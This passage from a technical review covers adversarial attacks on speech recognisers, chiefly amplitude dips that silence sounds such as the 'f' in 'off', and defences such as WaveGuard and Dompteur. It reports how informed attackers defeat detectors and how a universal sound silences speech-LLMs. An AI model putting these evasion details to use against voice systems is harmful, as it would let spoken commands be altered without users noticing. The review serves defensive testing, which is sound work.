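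Other results vary with the system and the attack. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which MP3 compression reduced the character error rate (CER), which is WER counted in letters, by a relative 21.31%. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes earlier work in which smoothing, resampling and quantisation worked best on short recordings. It also reports that combining speech coding with other processing worked better than either alone, on a system that recognised only a small set of keywords.

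For gain-like changes, the nearest evidence is the Kenansville telephone test, which fits the prediction, although that attack deleted weak components.

A neural network that cleans up speech could do more than a codec because it could learn what a damaged word should sound like, but it also gives the attacker a second model to fool. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* found that added noise could make such networks output speech with different words. Networks that generate speech by diffusion, which removes noise gradually, were harder to attack. At one comparable setting, the attack took louder noise on a diffusion network (an SNR of 7.9 dB) than on a network that predicts the clean speech directly (12.9 dB).

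### Comparing transcripts before and after a change

A defender can also try to detect an attack without repairing the speech. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) is based on the idea that slight changes to the audio easily change an adversarial transcript. It transcribes the recording, alters the audio slightly, transcribes it again and measures the CER between the two transcripts. It flags the recording if the CER exceeds a threshold.

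They tested five alterations. The first three were resampling, quantisation, and a filter that weakens low and high frequencies. The fourth reduced the recording to a mel spectrogram and rebuilt the sound from it. The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), models the vocal tract as a filter. It estimates that filter for every 25 milliseconds of speech, then passes random noise through it to make new speech.

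The tests used 100 Common Voice recordings and four added-noise attacks on DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial recording a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the last two columns, the attacker knew about the alteration and searched for noise that made the recogniser output the chosen sentence both before and after the recording was altered.

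| Alteration | AUC, targeted attacks | AUC, untargeted attack | AUC, informed attacker with noise peak limited to 500 | Average noise peak that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Quantisation | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2,461 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2,167 |

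Without a defence, the attack needed an average peak of only 81. An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore defeat filtering with little extra noise, while the mel and LPC versions required clearly audible noise, only 15 to 17 dB below the speech.

Defences that rebuild speech from LPC or a mel spectrogram may not work as well against gain changes as they do against added noise. Hussain and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past the LPC defence only by changing the phonetic information in the speech, which is hard to do with quiet noise. Silencing the "f" in "off" changes that information. The mel spectrogram also records the loudness of every frame, so speech rebuilt from it should still contain the dip in loudness.

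The untargeted attack was harder to detect because its transcripts stayed closer to the original words. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern with a different detector. This detector shifts a recording slightly in the direction that most affects the model's loss, and in a perpendicular direction, then measures how much the loss and the transcript change. Trained only on ordinary speech, it caught every targeted attack but missed some untargeted ones. Its overall accuracy was 87% on DeepSpeech and 82% on DeepSpeech 2. The untargeted attacks in that test had to change more than 40% of the characters, so a dip that changes one short word might be even harder to detect.

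### What the low WaveGuard scores mean

Wu and Rajan ran WaveGuard on their masking-based attacks and obtained AUCs of 0.52 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. These results don't establish that WaveGuard can't detect gain changes.

Those attacks changed faint, masked parts of the spectrum, whereas attenuation turns down the loud parts as well. WaveGuard also did badly against Carlini and Wagner's attack in Wu and Rajan's tests, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with about 1.00 in Hussain and colleagues' paper. One likely reason is that Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attacks as the target sentences. These still resembled the original words, so the transcript would have changed little even if WaveGuard's alteration restored the correct one. The score also covers the whole dataset, which may include attacks that never changed the transcript.

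Whether WaveGuard detects attenuation probably depends on how close the recogniser is to changing its answer. Suppose a 9 dB dip is just deep enough to turn "off" into "of". Slightly altering the audio might turn it back, and WaveGuard would detect the mismatch between the two transcripts. If the attacker silences the "f" completely, the recogniser may output "of" both times, leaving no mismatch to detect. A deeper, more audible dip could therefore be harder for WaveGuard to detect.

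WaveGuard can use any alteration, so a developer could try a fast compressor instead of a codec. If raising the quiet moments changes "of" to "off" in the transcript, the recording is worth checking further. Pumping, where the background noise dips for exactly as long as the voice, also suggests editing. Both ideas need testing on ordinary recordings, since phones and editing software change the gain for innocent reasons.

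### Checking a part against the whole

Yang and colleagues proposed a different consistency check, which Hussain and colleagues describe. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a recording separately, and the defender compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Ordinary speech should give similar text both times. An attack that relies on noise throughout the recording may fail when the recogniser processes only the first part.

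Later researchers fooled this check every time by searching for noise that worked with several different cuts. A gain attack might not need such a search. If the "f" in "turn off the" is damaged, the recogniser may write "turn of the" whether or not "kitchen light" follows. The check should work better when a dip causes errors in distant words, as a single altered phoneme did in the Kenansville study.

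### Training on dips and gaps

A developer can train the recogniser on perturbed recordings. For each recording, a program applies an amplitude dip of random depth, duration and position and leaves the correct transcript unchanged. Over many examples, the recogniser should learn to ignore shallow dips and rely more on context during deep ones.

Some recognisers already train on similarly altered speech. The SpecAugment training method, for example, blanks out random blocks of time and frequency in the recogniser's input. According to Shah and colleagues, it was the only such alteration in Whisper's training. This may help explain why Whisper's large model copes so well with missing frames, though they suspect its training data also included film soundtracks and other processed audio. Among the models they tested, larger ones tended to be more robust, while more hours of training data made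 only a minor difference.

Training can't restore information that the attacker removed. If "off" has lost its only distinctive sound, a better-trained recogniser can only make a better guess, and it may still output "on" with high confidence. Training on long gaps could also lead a model to output words that nobody said, or make it less sensitive to real silences, such as the one in "split".

Defences against added noise can make a recogniser less accurate on clean speech. Olivier and Raj recovered some robustness by combining Whisper with an existing defence, but the WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings was then 9%, compared with 1.6% for the large model without the defence. Training on random dips could reduce accuracy much less, because most of the speech stays intact, but nobody seems to have measured this. A developer would need to train the same model with and without dips, for the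 same amount of training, and compare the errors on clean speech.

Newer speech models are still vulnerable to attack. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) placed a short computed sound before recordings given to language models that accept speech. The sound could make a model return no text, and limiting its loudness did little to weaken the attack. Nafez and colleagues' 2026 attack on privately trained recognisers was also effective, although training on its noise undid much of the damage. Both attacks add sound, so the results don't show how current models would respond to a dip.

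### Limiting the recogniser to audible sound

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them easy to hear. They built on Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. For each frame, their system estimates which components people can hear and sets the rest to zero. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They trained the recogniser on speech processed this way, so it couldn't learn to depend on inaudible details.

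Ordinary Kaldi seems to depend on the inaudible components of its input. Its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when Eisenhofer and colleagues removed them.

They then attacked the new system with a search that took the filtering into account. The margin in the table is how far a component had to exceed the estimated hearing threshold for the system to keep it. Segmental SNR is the average of the SNRs of successive 16-millisecond pieces, and the table gives its mean over the successful attacks.

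| System | WER, clean speech | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, with masked noise | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | none |

The defence works largely as intended. A wider margin forces the attacker to add more noise, but it reduces performance on clean speech by up to 2 percentage points. The main reported increase in noise, 24.3 dB, is less certain because it comes from only two successful attacks. In a listening test with 355 people, ratings differed strongly between the recordings, but these included the untouched original and a deliberately bad version, which would have produced a difference on their own.

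This system should block Wu and Rajan's masking-based attacks, since it discards the components they alter. It would probably do little against a plain gain envelope. When an attacker turns down a whole frame, the masking and masked sounds get quieter together, so the system keeps almost the same components until the faintest ones drop below the threshold of hearing in silence. The dip still reaches the recogniser, and if it is deep enough to matter, listeners can probably already hear it.

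### Loudspeakers, rooms and calls

When an attack is played through a loudspeaker, the room's echo fills part of each dip. If a steady vowel is played in a room with a reverberation time of 0.52 seconds, and the direct sound and accumulated echo are equally strong at the microphone, complete silence in the file produces a dip of only 3 dB at first. The dip reaches 6 dB after 25 milliseconds and about 15 dB after 100. If the microphone is moved closer, so that the direct sound is 10 dB stronger than the echo, the dip starts at 10 dB and reaches 13 dB after 25 milliseconds. Longer dips and closer microphones therefore favour the attacker.

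Slow changes survive better because the echo has time to follow them. Per-band gains can survive too, as they did at 3.5 metres in O'Reilly and colleagues' attack on speaker verification. An attacker can also include simulated rooms in the search for a perturbation, as *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* did for added noise. But Hussain and colleagues note that attacks on voice assistants can fail if the volume, the distance or the make of loudspeaker changes.

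The microphone's gain control then reshapes whatever is left. Slow control barely affects a single short dip, but it raises the gain during a long one and makes the next word start too loud. During a call, the phone may also suppress background noise or stop sending sound when it detects silence, and the receiving end may fill the gap with artificial noise. A dip of 25 milliseconds is probably too short to trigger that, but several hundred milliseconds might be enough. These stages depend on the device, so a developer should record the sound that reaches the recogniser instead of assuming that the envelope arrives unchanged.

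### Testing a recogniser

A developer could start with a grid of the three main settings, applied to a few hundred recordings with reliable transcripts.

| Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Depth | 3, 6, 12, 20 and 40 dB, and silence |
| Duration of each dip | 25, 50, 100 and 200 ms |
| Position | Centred on vowels, on consonants, on word boundaries, or random |

This gives 96 combinations, or 48,000 transcripts for 500 recordings. The dips in every recording should add up to the same duration, such as eight dips of 25 milliseconds or one of 200, so that the effect of each dip's length can be separated from the effect of the total amount of speech altered. All dips should have the same ramps, and their starting points should vary by a few milliseconds so that they don't always line up with the recogniser's frames.

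The baseline is random placement of the same number of dips at the same depth. The random dips should fall within speech, because dips in pauses would make any other placement rule look effective. If consonant dips raise the WER by 6 points and random dips raise it by 5, targeting consonants has added little. The developer should repeat the random placement several times to see how much the result varies by chance.

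*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* rescales each altered recording to have the same energy as the original. That makes sense for added noise, but with amplitude modulation it would change speech that the perturbation left untouched. If the perturbation silenced a tenth of the energy, rescaling would raise the rest of the recording by about 0.5 dB. It is better to leave the rest unchanged and report the change in overall level.

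The grid measures typical behaviour, so the developer also needs a search for the most damaging placement in each recording. For a fair comparison, random placement should get the same number of attempts, because the worst of 100 random tries will look much worse than the average one. It helps to count inserted words separately, as a rise in them may mean that the model is inventing text in the gaps. It also helps to break the results down by speaker, because Shah and colleagues found that adversarial noise on LibriSpeech raised the error of Whisper's large model considerably more for women than for men.

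Testers can then repeat the same tests with each defence on, and again through a loudspeaker or a call if the product will be used that way. WaveGuard's results with informed attackers show that testing a defence also requires a search designed for the recogniser and the defence together.

People should also listen to a sample of the same files. One group can try to tell each altered recording from its original, while a second group, who haven't heard the originals, types out the words. If listeners miss the "f" in "off" as often as the recogniser does, the dip has removed the evidence for that sound, and the safest response to a command may be to ask the speaker to repeat it. If listeners hear "off" easily but the recogniser writes "of", the recording is a good candidate for further training.
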